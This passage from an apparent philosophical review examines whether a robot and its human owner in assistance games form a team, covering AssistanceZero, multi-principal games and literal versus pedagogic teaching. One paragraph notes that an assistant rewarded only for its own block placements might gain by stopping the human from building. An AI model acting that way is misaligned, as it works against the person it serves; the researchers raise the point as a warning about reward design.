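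The coordinator's plan may also be bad advice for a robot acting alone. Nayyar and colleagues point out that their result about what the controllers can safely forget holds only when all the controllers' strategies are chosen jointly. If one controller's behaviour depends on the whole shared history, another may need that history to predict it. Suppose an owner alternates between the straight and the crossed code each time she uses the robot. A robot that keeps only the current state and its probabilities for θ would be doing its part in an optimal pair, but would do badly with her because it forgets which code she used last.

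### Three places for the joint reasoning

The robot can do the joint reasoning while it works. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) tests an assistant called CLIPS that infers how likely each of a person's possible goals is. One version samples a goal from these probabilities, then follows the optimal joint policy for that goal, which covers both players' actions. Another version chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the likely goals. The joint-policy version can be less safe. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would make another goal unreachable, the expected-cost version keeps both within reach.

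The joint-policy version only partly fits the team reading, because it plans for a pair who both know the goal and so doesn't include anything the person should do to reveal what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make a similar simplification in their one-round method, where the robot plans as though the pair will be a "hive mind" once it knows the goal. They consider full planning over the robot's beliefs too slow to do while the robot is working.

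Alternatively, the designer can do the joint reasoning beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction and Malik and colleagues' faster planner both allow this. The program computes the pair, and the robot stores its own half. The robot then behaves as a team reasoner would, at least until something changes. Suppose the owner in the button game moves her desk, so that the crossed code is now the one that needs no walking, and the robot has the new floor plan. A robot that computes the best pair as it works switches to the crossed code immediately. A robot with a stored policy keeps to the straight code until the designer replaces the policy. A robot that best-responds to a record of the owner's habits switches only after she does.

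Team reasoning explains why the robot has its stored policy and not another. That is enough to make the robot a team member if we treat it and its designer as one system, but not if a team member must itself compare policy pairs.

Finally, there may be no joint reasoning at all. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues proposed modeling assistance as a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the person is part of the environment and her goal is a part of the state that the assistant can't see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this model as a special case of an assistance game. In their own model, however, the human is one of two actors who solve the problem together, which lets the model represent her incentive to teach.

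Malik and colleagues use a cooking example to show when a robot can treat a person as part of its environment. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and she and the robot each prepare one ingredient at a time. If she chooses ingredients based only on her recipe and what is already on the table, the robot can use a fixed description of her, as it would for any other part of the kitchen. If she also considers what the robot will infer from her choice, her behaviour depends on the robot's policy, so a fixed description no longer works.

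*NOPA* (2023), a method for home assistants, follows Fern's pattern. The helper infers the other agent's goal from what she has done so far. Its reward is the probability that her goal has been met, minus a penalty for the helper's own action. This calculation doesn't include what she ought to do, so the method fits the individual reading.

### AssistanceZero

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues, also involves no joint reasoning, and it works on a far larger problem. Finding its best response to a fixed human model again means solving a POMDP, but unlike the coordinator's POMDP, this one includes only the assistant's choices.

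The problem is still hard because the building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, a player has over 20,000 possible actions, and there are too many possible houses for the assistant to keep a separate probability for each. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error, but the assistant built essentially none of the house. They think it learned to do almost nothing because most early attempts to place a block are wrong and lose points.

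As a remedy, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Its share of the house rose from about 2 to 3.5 per cent, but they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from placing blocks herself. The common payoff removes this incentive, so it matters even though the assistant reasons as an individual.

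AssistanceZero succeeds by separating predicting the house from choosing what to do. A neural network takes in the history so far and estimates the probability of each kind of block at each place in the finished house, predicts the human's next action, suggests an action for the assistant, and estimates the reward still to come. A tree search then simulates sequences of assistant actions, using the predictions to fill in the human's actions and the reward the pair receives. The network learns to imitate the search's choices and to improve its predictions, and the cycle repeats.

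This search uses forecasts of the human's actions but never looks for a better policy for her. The trained assistant built 27 per cent of the house with the simulated human. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the individual reasoning, too, can be finished before the robot starts work.

The solution then depends on the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Some were trained only to earn reward, some to imitate the recordings, and some combined imitation with a search for reward, a method called piKL. The table lists the main types and their error in predicting people building alone, where lower is better.

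| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation and search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-only models build much faster than people and predict them poorly. The imitation model predicts people well but builds too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate. The researchers chose piKL, which does well at both prediction and building speed and produced assistants that also worked with the other models.

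Laidlaw and colleagues formally define the human's policy as depending only on the state and θ. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but the result in that paper also lets her policy depend on what the robot believes. The difference matters for teaching. An owner with four possible wishes and two buttons can make her wish clear in two presses, but only if her second press depends on what the robot learned from the first. If the state doesn't record the first press, a fixed rule from wishes to buttons makes her press the same button twice. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues used models with a memory of earlier actions because these predicted people better.

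They then tested AssistanceZero with real people. After building a house once for practice, each participant built it four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

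AssistanceZero fits the individual reading, although its human model may contain some results of team reasoning. Half of the recordings show people building with a skilled human helper, and those pairs may well have reasoned as teams. But the assistant responds to the results of that reasoning as it would to any other habit.

### Learning a joint policy separately

Laidlaw and colleagues measure an assistant by how much it helps a given human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, whose 2026 algorithms let a human and an assistant learn over many rounds, measure the two of them against the best joint policy. In each round the human has a wish, which may differ from the last one. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Their assistance regret after T rounds is

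α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward they actually earned)

For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the algorithms keep this regret to roughly T^¾ after T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 points after 10,000 rounds, or a tenth of a point per round, and the regret per round keeps shrinking as T grows. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of what the best policy pair would have earned.

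The 63 per cent figure comes from the problem of covering as many items as possible with a limited number of sets. Suppose an owner may want any of 100 dishes. The robot can bring one of many trays, each with the ingredients for some of the dishes. The owner can send the robot one of five signals, which have no other effect. The robot's policy assigns a tray to each signal, so the pair can use at most five trays. They succeed if one of those trays has the ingredients for the dish she wants. Finding the best pair of policies therefore means finding the five trays that together cover the most dishes.

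A simple method is to keep adding the tray that covers the most new dishes. At each step, some tray closes at least a fifth of the gap between the current coverage and the best possible, so after five steps the gap is at most 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the best. With k trays it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which approaches 1/e as k grows. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any fraction of the best coverage above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, so a fast way to do it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that seem to have none. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a different algorithm that also reaches 1 − 1/e. They show that no efficient learning algorithm can do better unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised methods exist for that whole family.

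This limit applies even to a single planner who controls both players, so it is a problem for the team reading in large games. Gold and Sugden's fourth premise requires the members to know which combination is best, but if they can only approximate it, two members who calculate separately may arrive at different plans. The guarantee also allows a poor equilibrium. If we rescale the payoffs in the button game to run from 0 to 1, the crossed code is worth about 0.83 of the straight code, so a pair that kept using it would satisfy the guarantee. One could compute the best pair exactly in such a small game, though.

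The results assume that the sequence of wishes is fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each wish after studying the pair's past behaviour, separate players would be at a disadvantage to a coordinator. With three possible wishes and two signals, a coordinator can secretly pick one wish to leave out in each round and prepare both players for the other two, so they succeed two thirds of the time whatever the adversary does. Players who randomise independently can't match their choices in this way. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the adversary can always find a wish on which these players succeed at most half the time.

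In the algorithms, the human's program does the joint reasoning. It uses her past wishes to compute a policy for each player, then carries out her half. For each human action, the assistant's program records how much reward its responses have earned and shifts towards the better ones. It needs only its possible actions and the rewards it has observed. The proof works because her plan changes rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, so the players lose little reward while it catches up.

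The assistant is thus an individual reasoner, while the human behaves like a team member in Bacharach's sense. She does her part in the joint plan before the assistant has learned its part, although she could often get more reward in the short run by adapting to the assistant's current behavior. This is a lot to ask of a person, who would need to run the planning program or something like it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get a faster rate, roughly the square root of T, if the two players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. When the human's plan changes, she spells out the assistant's new policy in this code, and the assistant decodes it and carries it out. The assistant always has a part in a joint plan, but it doesn't choose the plan or compare it with others. This makes the human the coordinator and the assistant one of the passive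 controllers.

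## Is the objective the team's or only the human's?

A robot could work out the best plan for the pair and still pursue a goal that belongs only to the human. Gold and Sugden's scheme for team reasoning refers to an objective that every member of the group wants to advance. In an assistance game, the shared payoff depends only on what the human wants, and the robot has no wishes of its own. Whether that payoff can be a team's objective depends on what the researchers mean by a shared reward and on what makes a group a team.

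### What the researchers wrote

The papers on assistance games support both answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the game cooperative and describe a problem that the two players "collectively solve". Malik and colleagues put the human and the robot "on the same team". In their solutions, the human gives up some immediate reward to send a clearer signal, so the robot learns faster. Malik and colleagues attribute this coordination to teammates "reasoning about helping each other".

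But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also define the players as "a human or principal" and "a robot or agent". In economics, a principal wants a job done and an agent does it on her behalf. Malik and colleagues want AI systems to act according to their user's objectives, and they judge the robot by the value it attains "for the human". Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, also describe the relationship both ways, saying that the robot acts on behalf of a human principal and that the two share the same goal.

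These descriptions are compatible if "team" refers to how the human and robot work together and "principal" to whose wishes count. The paper introduces a model for engineers, so we can infer little from its wording about which theory of agency its authors would accept.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot shouldn't come to want coffee for itself because its owner does, though they do want it to bring her some. This warning doesn't rule out the team reading, because the robot can want her to have coffee without wanting any itself. A nurse who learns that a patient would like coffee doesn't usually start wanting a cup herself, but she can share his goal of getting him one. The formal game works the same way. Its reward function scores whole situations, so both players get the same reward when the owner has coffee, whichever of them made it.

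### What a team's objective has to be

Theories of team agency disagree about how closely a team's objective must follow what its members want as individuals. Sugden (2000), in *Team Preferences*, gives the example of his family's discussions of their summer holidays, which start from shared understandings such as "we prefer self-catering to hotels, and hotels to campsites". He argues that such team preferences need not be reducible to individual preferences, or even constructed out of them. In a passage quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, he imagines a group that acts on an objective ranking pubs above wine bars, even though each member would rather go to a wine bar.

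On Sugden's account, a team's preferences needn't combine those of all its members and could match those of just one, so the human's reward could be the team's objective, though it need not be. For Sugden, a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it, and its preferences show in what it decides as a team. Giving both players the same reward doesn't ensure that either of them regards it as "ours".

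Bacharach ties the group's objective more closely to its members. In his lifeboat example, the group's objective is the one everyone has, to reach land as quickly as possible. He also accepts a Paretian constraint, which means roughly that if one outcome is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the team. An assistance game satisfies this constraint, unlike Sugden's pub-going group. If we treat the robot's payoff as what the robot wants, the players agree about every outcome, like the people in the lifeboat. If we say that the robot wants nothing, the team only has to respect the human's preferences.

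Gold and Sugden assume in their examples that someone who identifies with a group wants to promote its members' combined interests, which they measure in one case by the average payoff. Suppose the robot's welfare is the same, c, in every outcome. If R is the human's reward, the average is (R + c)/2, which ranks outcomes exactly as R does. So if only the human's welfare depends on the outcome, promoting the pair's combined interests is the same as maximizing her reward.

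Sugden's later work is harder to reconcile with the team reading. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014), he describes team members who aim at common interests instead of maximising a common utility function. Even a market sale can express this kind of intention, since it can benefit both buyer and seller. When we counted the shared payoff as a gain for the robot, the crossed code in the button game passed Sugden's test. But if the payoff is only a score that the robot's program maximises, the robot gains nothing from fetching the right thing, and the cooperation isn't mutually beneficial.

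### Can a team serve one member's private goal?

We can put the doubt about the team reading as an argument with four premises:

1. A team has an objective of its own.
2. One member's private objective is not the team's own, even if the other members help her achieve it.
3. The only objective in an assistance game is the human's reward.
4. The human's reward is private to her.

Conclusion: the human and the robot are not a team.

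The human's reward is private in one sense, because only she observes θ, which it depends on, but it can still be a team's objective. Neighbours can search for a lost dog that only its owner would recognise, all wanting to find it and all knowing that the others do too. Similarly, the human and the robot can both know that they want the expected common payoff J to be high. The robot can compare policy pairs by J without knowing θ. Common knowledge of J would meet the requirement in Gold and Sugden's scheme that the members know which objective they are advancing.

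"Private" could also mean that only the human has a stake in the outcome. The argument then relies on the second premise, and some ordinary human teams seem to be counterexamples to it. The crew of a chartered yacht may not care which island they visit, but their objective is to take the client where she wants to go, and they work out together who should steer and who should handle the sails.

A defender of the argument can answer that the client isn't part of the crew. The example shows that two robots serving one owner could form a team, but not that the owner would belong to it. A patient learning to walk again with a physiotherapist is a closer parallel. The recovery is his, only he can feel how much a step hurts, and both of them have to act. They can still ask "what should we do today?" and each do their part. The person who benefits and has the private information is therefore also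 a member of the team.

Donald Regan's cooperative utilitarianism goes further. It holds that each of us ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences, given how the non-cooperators behave. The cooperators pursue the good of all people, including those who don't cooperate. Gold and Sugden treat this as a theory of team agency, so in at least one such theory a team's objective extends well beyond its members' interests.

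We can repair the second premise by saying that one person's goal becomes a team's objective only when the others make it theirs. The physiotherapist chose to make her patient's recovery her goal, and she can object if he is mistaken about what will help. The robot had no such choice, because its designer gave it the objective. Margaret Gilbert's theory of plural subjects, in which people form a group by exchanging commitments that obligate them to one another, gives this version of the argument some support. Bacharach's theory doesn't require such a choice, so the robot could still be a team member in his sense, though probably not in Gilbert's.

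### How the robot differs from an employee

A physiotherapist also has interests of her own, such as pay and free time. Principal–agent theory, the source of the terms in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, is about people in this position. An employer wants profit, the employee wants other things, and the employer has to find incentives that lead the employee to act in the firm's interest.

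Suppose a café pays its cook £2 for each pie. She can make 20 careful pies in a day or 30 careless ones. The cook knows the owner wants careful pies, but she earns £60 by rushing and only £40 by taking care. Changing her pay might change what she does, but explaining the owner's wishes again wouldn't. The management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" collects many real cases of this mistake.

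A robot in an assistance game, by contrast, has no use for £60, but it would slow down as soon as it learned that the owner preferred carefully made pies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the difference in information between principal and agent, because if we could write down the correct reward function, we could program it into the robot. This assumes that the robot will pursue whatever objective its designers specify. That is true by definition in an assistance game, but the designers of a real robot have to make it true.

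An employee can come closer to the robot's position by taking on the firm's aims. Gold and Sugden give a numerical example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which we can retell with two workers. Each gets 8 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that worker gets 0 and the other gets 10. A self-interested worker does better by slacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose both care only about their average payoff:

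| | Worker 2 works hard | Worker 2 slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 works hard | 8 | 5 |
| Worker 1 slacks | 5 | 6 |

The workers no longer have a conflict of interest, but if Worker 1 expects the other to slack, she still does better by slacking too, which gives her 6 instead of 5. These devoted employees now share a payoff, as the human and the robot do from the start, and they still have to find the better equilibrium.

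### The robot as a devoted individual

Tuomela distinguishes between reasoning in the we-mode, where people ask what "we" should do, and in the I-mode, where they ask what "I" should do. *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (Hakli, Miller and Tuomela, 2010) connects this distinction with Bacharach's theory. Someone can work for a group while still reasoning in the I-mode, which need not be selfish. Il Sole 24 Ore's account of Tuomela, *Mind the Economy/Justice 164*, gives the example of helping a stranger in the street out of a sense of humanity.

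Someone is in the pro-group I-mode when the good of a group is among her personal aims. In *Social Ontology*, Tuomela describes her as functioning "as a 'private' person" while acting at least partly for the group. In *The Philosophy of Sociality*, he similarly distinguishes promoting a group's ethos (the goals, values and norms that define it) as an end of one's own from accepting it for the group.

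The pro-group I-mode fits AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, well, because the assistant plans only its own actions but aims to get the builder's house built. The one difference is that the assistant works for the human and not for a group that includes itself. This doesn't change what the assistant does because, as we saw, the average welfare of the human and the assistant ranks outcomes the same way the human's reward does.

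The description fits less well if the robot compares policy pairs and carries out its half of the best one, because it is then working out what the pair should do. Tuomela, in *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, defends three criteria for the we-mode. The first is that members act for a group reason, which this robot does if it brings the muffin tin because that is its part in the joint plan. The second, collectivity, requires roughly that the goal be achieved for one member only if it is achieved for all, which a common payoff guarantees. The third, collective commitment, requires the members to bind themselves to the goal together. The definition of an assistance game includes no such commitment, since the owner has promised the robot nothing and nobody has asked the robot for a promise. So even a robot that plans for the pair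 is only partly in the we-mode.

In *Joint actions*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2023) questions whether Tuomela can separate the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode, and Ludwig argues that an individualist account could satisfy all three of Tuomela's criteria. *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, a formal analysis, concludes that team reasoning recommends the same actions as one type of I-mode intention, so an important part of the we-mode reduces to the I-mode with certain preferences. It also describes situations in which team reasoning doesn't guarantee successful cooperation and pro-group intentions do better. Hakli and colleagues disagree, because they think Bacharach's mathematical results support the claim that the we-mode is irreducible.

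The disagreement depends partly on which preferences we allow an individual to have. In the button game, a robot that is certain its owner uses the crossed code expects −2 from the straight code and 8 from the crossed one. If we gave it a bonus of 11 for using the straight code, on the grounds that this is its part in the best plan, it would use the straight code whatever it expected her to do. It would formally be an individual maximising its own payoff, but it would act exactly like a simple team reasoner. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* defends a general claim of this kind, that team reasoning is a particular way of transforming payoffs, against the consensus among team reasoning theorists.

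Whatever the merits of this approach for people, in an assistance game the bonus makes the robot's payoff differ from the human's reward. If the owner uses the crossed code, the robot will bring her the wrong thing every time and get 9 points while she gets −2. So a designer who wants the robot to reason as a team member without changing the game has to change how the robot chooses rather than its payoff.

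### Several humans, one robot

With a single owner, it is at least clear whose reward matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending the model to a robot that serves several people with competing objectives, and Fickinger and colleagues analyse such games. Each human h has her own reward function Rₕ, which the robot doesn't know. The designer chooses a social welfare function W that combines these rewards into one objective for the robot, such as their sum or the reward of whoever is worst off. The robot maximises W but each human still maximises her own Rₕ, so the game no longer has a common payoff.

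This gives people a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose the robot watches each person demonstrate a task and then acts on behalf of them all. A person's total payoff is

α × (reward from her own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (reward from what the robot does afterwards)

If α is small, a person cares mostly about what the robot will do later, so she loses little by giving a misleading demonstration. Ideally, the designer would use a procedure under which each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues use a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that few such procedures exist. When α is small enough, such a procedure, if it involves no randomness, must either limit the robot to two possible courses of action or let one person decide. Letting one person decide causes no conflict in an ordinary assistance game, which has only one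 human, but in a shared household it would make the robot that person's assistant.

They also tested how a person could mislead a common learning method. Two simulated humans each showed the robot one path through a 5 × 6 grid whose squares differed in three features. The robot inferred a single reward function from both paths and acted on it. The second human valued the first two features and didn't care about the third. She did best by showing the path she liked most when the first human valued only the first feature, but she did better by showing a different path when the first human valued only the third.

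She did this by exaggerating. The researchers used the average number of visits to each feature as a stand-in for what the robot would learn. If she wants that average to be 10 for some feature, and the other person's path visits it 4 times, she should aim for 16 visits. Their program balanced this gain in influence against the reward she lost by taking a worse path.

That loss can keep people honest if it is large enough. In another version of the game, each person takes T turns choosing among several options and receives the reward from each choice. The robot treats each person's most frequent choice as their vote, then makes one choice for everyone by plurality. Suppose three options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to one person. To change her vote, she has to pass over her favourite in at least half of her turns, which loses her at least 0.1 × T/2. She can't gain more than 0.5 from the robot's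 single choice, so she never benefits from misleading it if T is greater than 10. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general result of this form. If each person has only one turn, they can still benefit from misleading the robot, but with three people and three options this happens in fewer cases than with lying in an ordinary vote.

Honest demonstrations may still tell the robot too little. If one owner values A at 0.51, another values B at 0.51, and both value C at 0.49, they honestly choose A and B every time, and the robot never learns how much they value C. Choosing A or B gives the owners 0.51 in total, while C would give them 0.98. This can't happen with one owner, because her favourite is also the robot's best choice. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't made that choice before, so that she has to reveal her whole ranking.

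It is unclear who "we" are in these games, because the robot may be the only player trying to maximise W. Gold and Sugden describe a form of team reasoning for groups in which only some members think of themselves as a team. Those members choose the actions that are best for the whole group, given what the others do. If the robot is the only such member, it chooses its best response to the humans, so the team and individual readings lead to the same action.

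The humans may also already be a team, as Sugden's family is when it plans a holiday. A robot could serve the family's preferences instead of combining those of its members, and the results can differ. Suppose each person in Sugden's pub-going group gets more reward from a wine bar than from a pub. A robot that maximized either the sum of their rewards or the reward of the worst-off person would book a wine bar. To find out that they go to pubs, the robot would have to learn from what they do together.

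## Must the human also act as a team member?

A robot can be useful to someone who pays no attention to it, as AssistanceZero is to people who are simply building their own houses. But in many assistance games, the pair can reach the highest payoff only if the human considers what the robot will learn from her actions. She can do this without reasoning as a team member, because an individual who predicts the robot's responses will often have reason to teach it.

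Researchers call a human literal if she acts as if she were alone, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions partly to teach the robot. They call a robot literal if it assumes the human is literal, and pragmatic if it assumes she is pedagogic.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1. Only the human knows θ, and the robot initially considers every value equally likely.

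A literal human makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. Making one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is, so she has no reason to do so unless θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options tie.

A literal robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. It does best by acting on the average, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

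A human who foresees these responses can compare the totals for both rounds:

| The human makes | The robot makes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Her best choice is now to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. If θ is 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples loses her 0.02 in the first round but raises the value of what the robot makes from 45.9 to 50.

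This is the optimal equilibrium of the game, and the robot's responses are the same as before. The human reached it as an individual, by predicting what the robot would do and choosing her best response, so teaching is not evidence of team reasoning. Teaching also raises the average payoff only slightly here, from 69 to about 69.3, because θ falls in the middle interval just 11 per cent of the time.

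Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that if a robot learning from demonstrations assumes the human acts as an expert working alone would, the human's best response may be to act differently. They warn designers to expect this from experienced users, since wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs.

### Teaching by demonstration

They also tested teaching in a larger, simulated task. In the first half of the game, the human steers a robot around a grid while it learns. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward on each square depends on its distance from several fixed points, and θ gives each point a weight between −1 and 1.

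The robot was a literal one. It looked for weights that would explain the human's path as the work of someone pursuing reward alone. An expert demonstration in this task goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there, which teaches the robot where that square is but little else. The researchers' teaching program instead chose the path that maximised

(reward along the path) − η × (squared distance between what the path shows and what the robot should learn)

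Here "what the path shows" is a count of how much the path passes near each point, and the robot should learn the counts it would expect if it knew θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for a clearer lesson. On a map with two good areas, the program visited both, and the robot's estimate of the rewards came much closer to the true rewards.

The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, once with 3 features (the fixed points) and once with 10. In both cases, teaching led the robot to lose less reward in the second half and to estimate the reward function more accurately on two other measures. On those two measures the advantage was larger with 3 features, perhaps because there is less to teach.

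No people took part in this experiment. The teaching program had the exact value of θ and a model of how the robot learned, so the results show what a well-informed teacher could achieve, not what an ordinary owner would do.

A follow-up test varied how skilled the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her path. If the robot expects perfection, she cannot show it which reward function is hers, because many different ones have the same best path. The robot lost the least reward when it expected her to be good but not perfect. A designer can therefore make a robot easier to teach without giving it any model of teaching.

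### When each allows for the other

In both examples only the human takes the other player's reasoning into account. The robot could also allow for the fact that she is teaching, she could allow for that in turn, and so on without end. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) avoid this regress by looking for a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, in which her way of teaching and the robot's way of interpreting her fit each other.

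Let Q be the best performance the pair can expect after a given pair of actions, when the human wants θ and the robot has belief b. Two relations have to hold together:

- The human chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). She usually picks better actions over worse ones, and the larger β is, the more reliably she does so.
- The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying b(θ) by the probability that she would have chosen this action if she wanted θ.

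Q depends on the robot's new belief, because a better-informed robot will be more helpful later. The new belief depends on how the human chooses, which depends on Q. At the equilibrium these values are consistent with each other, and a program can find them by working backwards from the end of the game. The method assumes that the human can roughly work out what the robot believes.

In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person wants to make soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The person spends one turn waiting. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so she probably wants soup. When the person does exactly the same things with a literal robot, it fails to draw this conclusion, and the dish comes out wrong.

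They also computed how often a simulated human and robot would cook the right dish when there were four recipes and the robot began with no idea which one the human wanted.

| The human's reliability | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but both players change at once in each row, so the table doesn't show what happens if the robot expects teaching and the human doesn't teach.

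A game can also have several such equilibria. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The robot could take the blue button to mean the blue object or the red one, and either reading works if she expects it. The button game also had two codes, but here neither is better, so team reasoning can't choose between them. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people would settle on matching colours because that choice stands out. Their equilibrium requires each player's strategy to suit the other's, and two individuals can achieve that if they happen to start from the same convention.

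### Which mistake is safer?

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) considers a designer who doesn't know whether people will teach the robot. In its example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

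Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a human who was teaching would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was only walking to the other side, the pragmatic robot has become certain on little evidence. A literal robot with a pedagogic human makes the opposite error and infers too little.

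Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always have the same order. Write V(human, robot) for the expected common payoff:

V(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ V(pedagogic, literal) ≥ V(literal, literal) ≥ V(literal, pragmatic)

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her.
2. The pedagogic human chooses her behaviour with the literal robot in mind, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
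3. The literal robot is by definition the best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with her.

This holds in every common-payoff game. It requires only that the human do no worse with the literal robot than if she hadn't tried to teach, so she doesn't have to teach perfectly. The proof doesn't use team reasoning, since each robot responds to a human policy that it takes as given.

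Of the two mismatched pairs, then, a pedagogic human with a literal robot never does worse than a literal human with a pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot may be the safer choice. But the two pairs contain different humans, and the designer chooses only the robot. If the human teaches with probability ω, the pragmatic robot has the higher expected payoff when

ω × [V(pedagogic, pragmatic) − V(pedagogic, literal)] > (1 − ω) × [V(literal, literal) − V(literal, pragmatic)]

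The proof shows that neither bracket is negative, but not which is larger. A designer who thinks most people teach might still do better with a pragmatic robot, so the choice depends on how people behave.

### What people did

To find out, Milli and Dragan used recordings from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others also earned money for the points of a second person, who they were told would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid. This teaching group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

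The researchers then had a literal and a pragmatic robot guess the reward function from each recording. As the proof implies, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach. According to the proof, this shouldn't happen if the pragmatic robot's model of those people is right. Although the difference wasn't statistically significant, the pragmatic robot showed no advantage with the people it was designed to learn from.

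Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those who were. When the researchers simulated a population in which 70 per cent followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

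They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles, teaching at each step with probability α. The best single value of α for the whole teaching group was 0.5, and the pragmatic robot guessed correctly 97 per cent of the time for simulated people of this kind. Its accuracy fell to 90 per cent when each simulated person had her own α, estimated from a real participant.

Milli and Dragan point out that this can't be the full explanation, because a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have outperformed the literal one. Real people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways, which the literal robot handled better.

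One might expect a more accurate model of people to solve the problem. The researchers gave the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicted the demonstrations far better, and its guesses didn't improve. They show with a small example that better predictions of behaviour can even lead to worse guesses about what someone wants. Suppose a robot has records of nine requests, made with three signals:

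| | Left signal | Middle signal | Right signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wanted A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The person wanted B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly, so it gives the middle signal a probability of 1/3 whether the person wants A or B. If the robot uses this model and treats A and B as equally likely beforehand, it learns nothing from the middle signal and assigns the three correct answers a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. Another model wrongly assumes that people who want B use the middle signal two thirds of the time. It predicts the signals less well, but it gives the correct answers a higher joint probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148.

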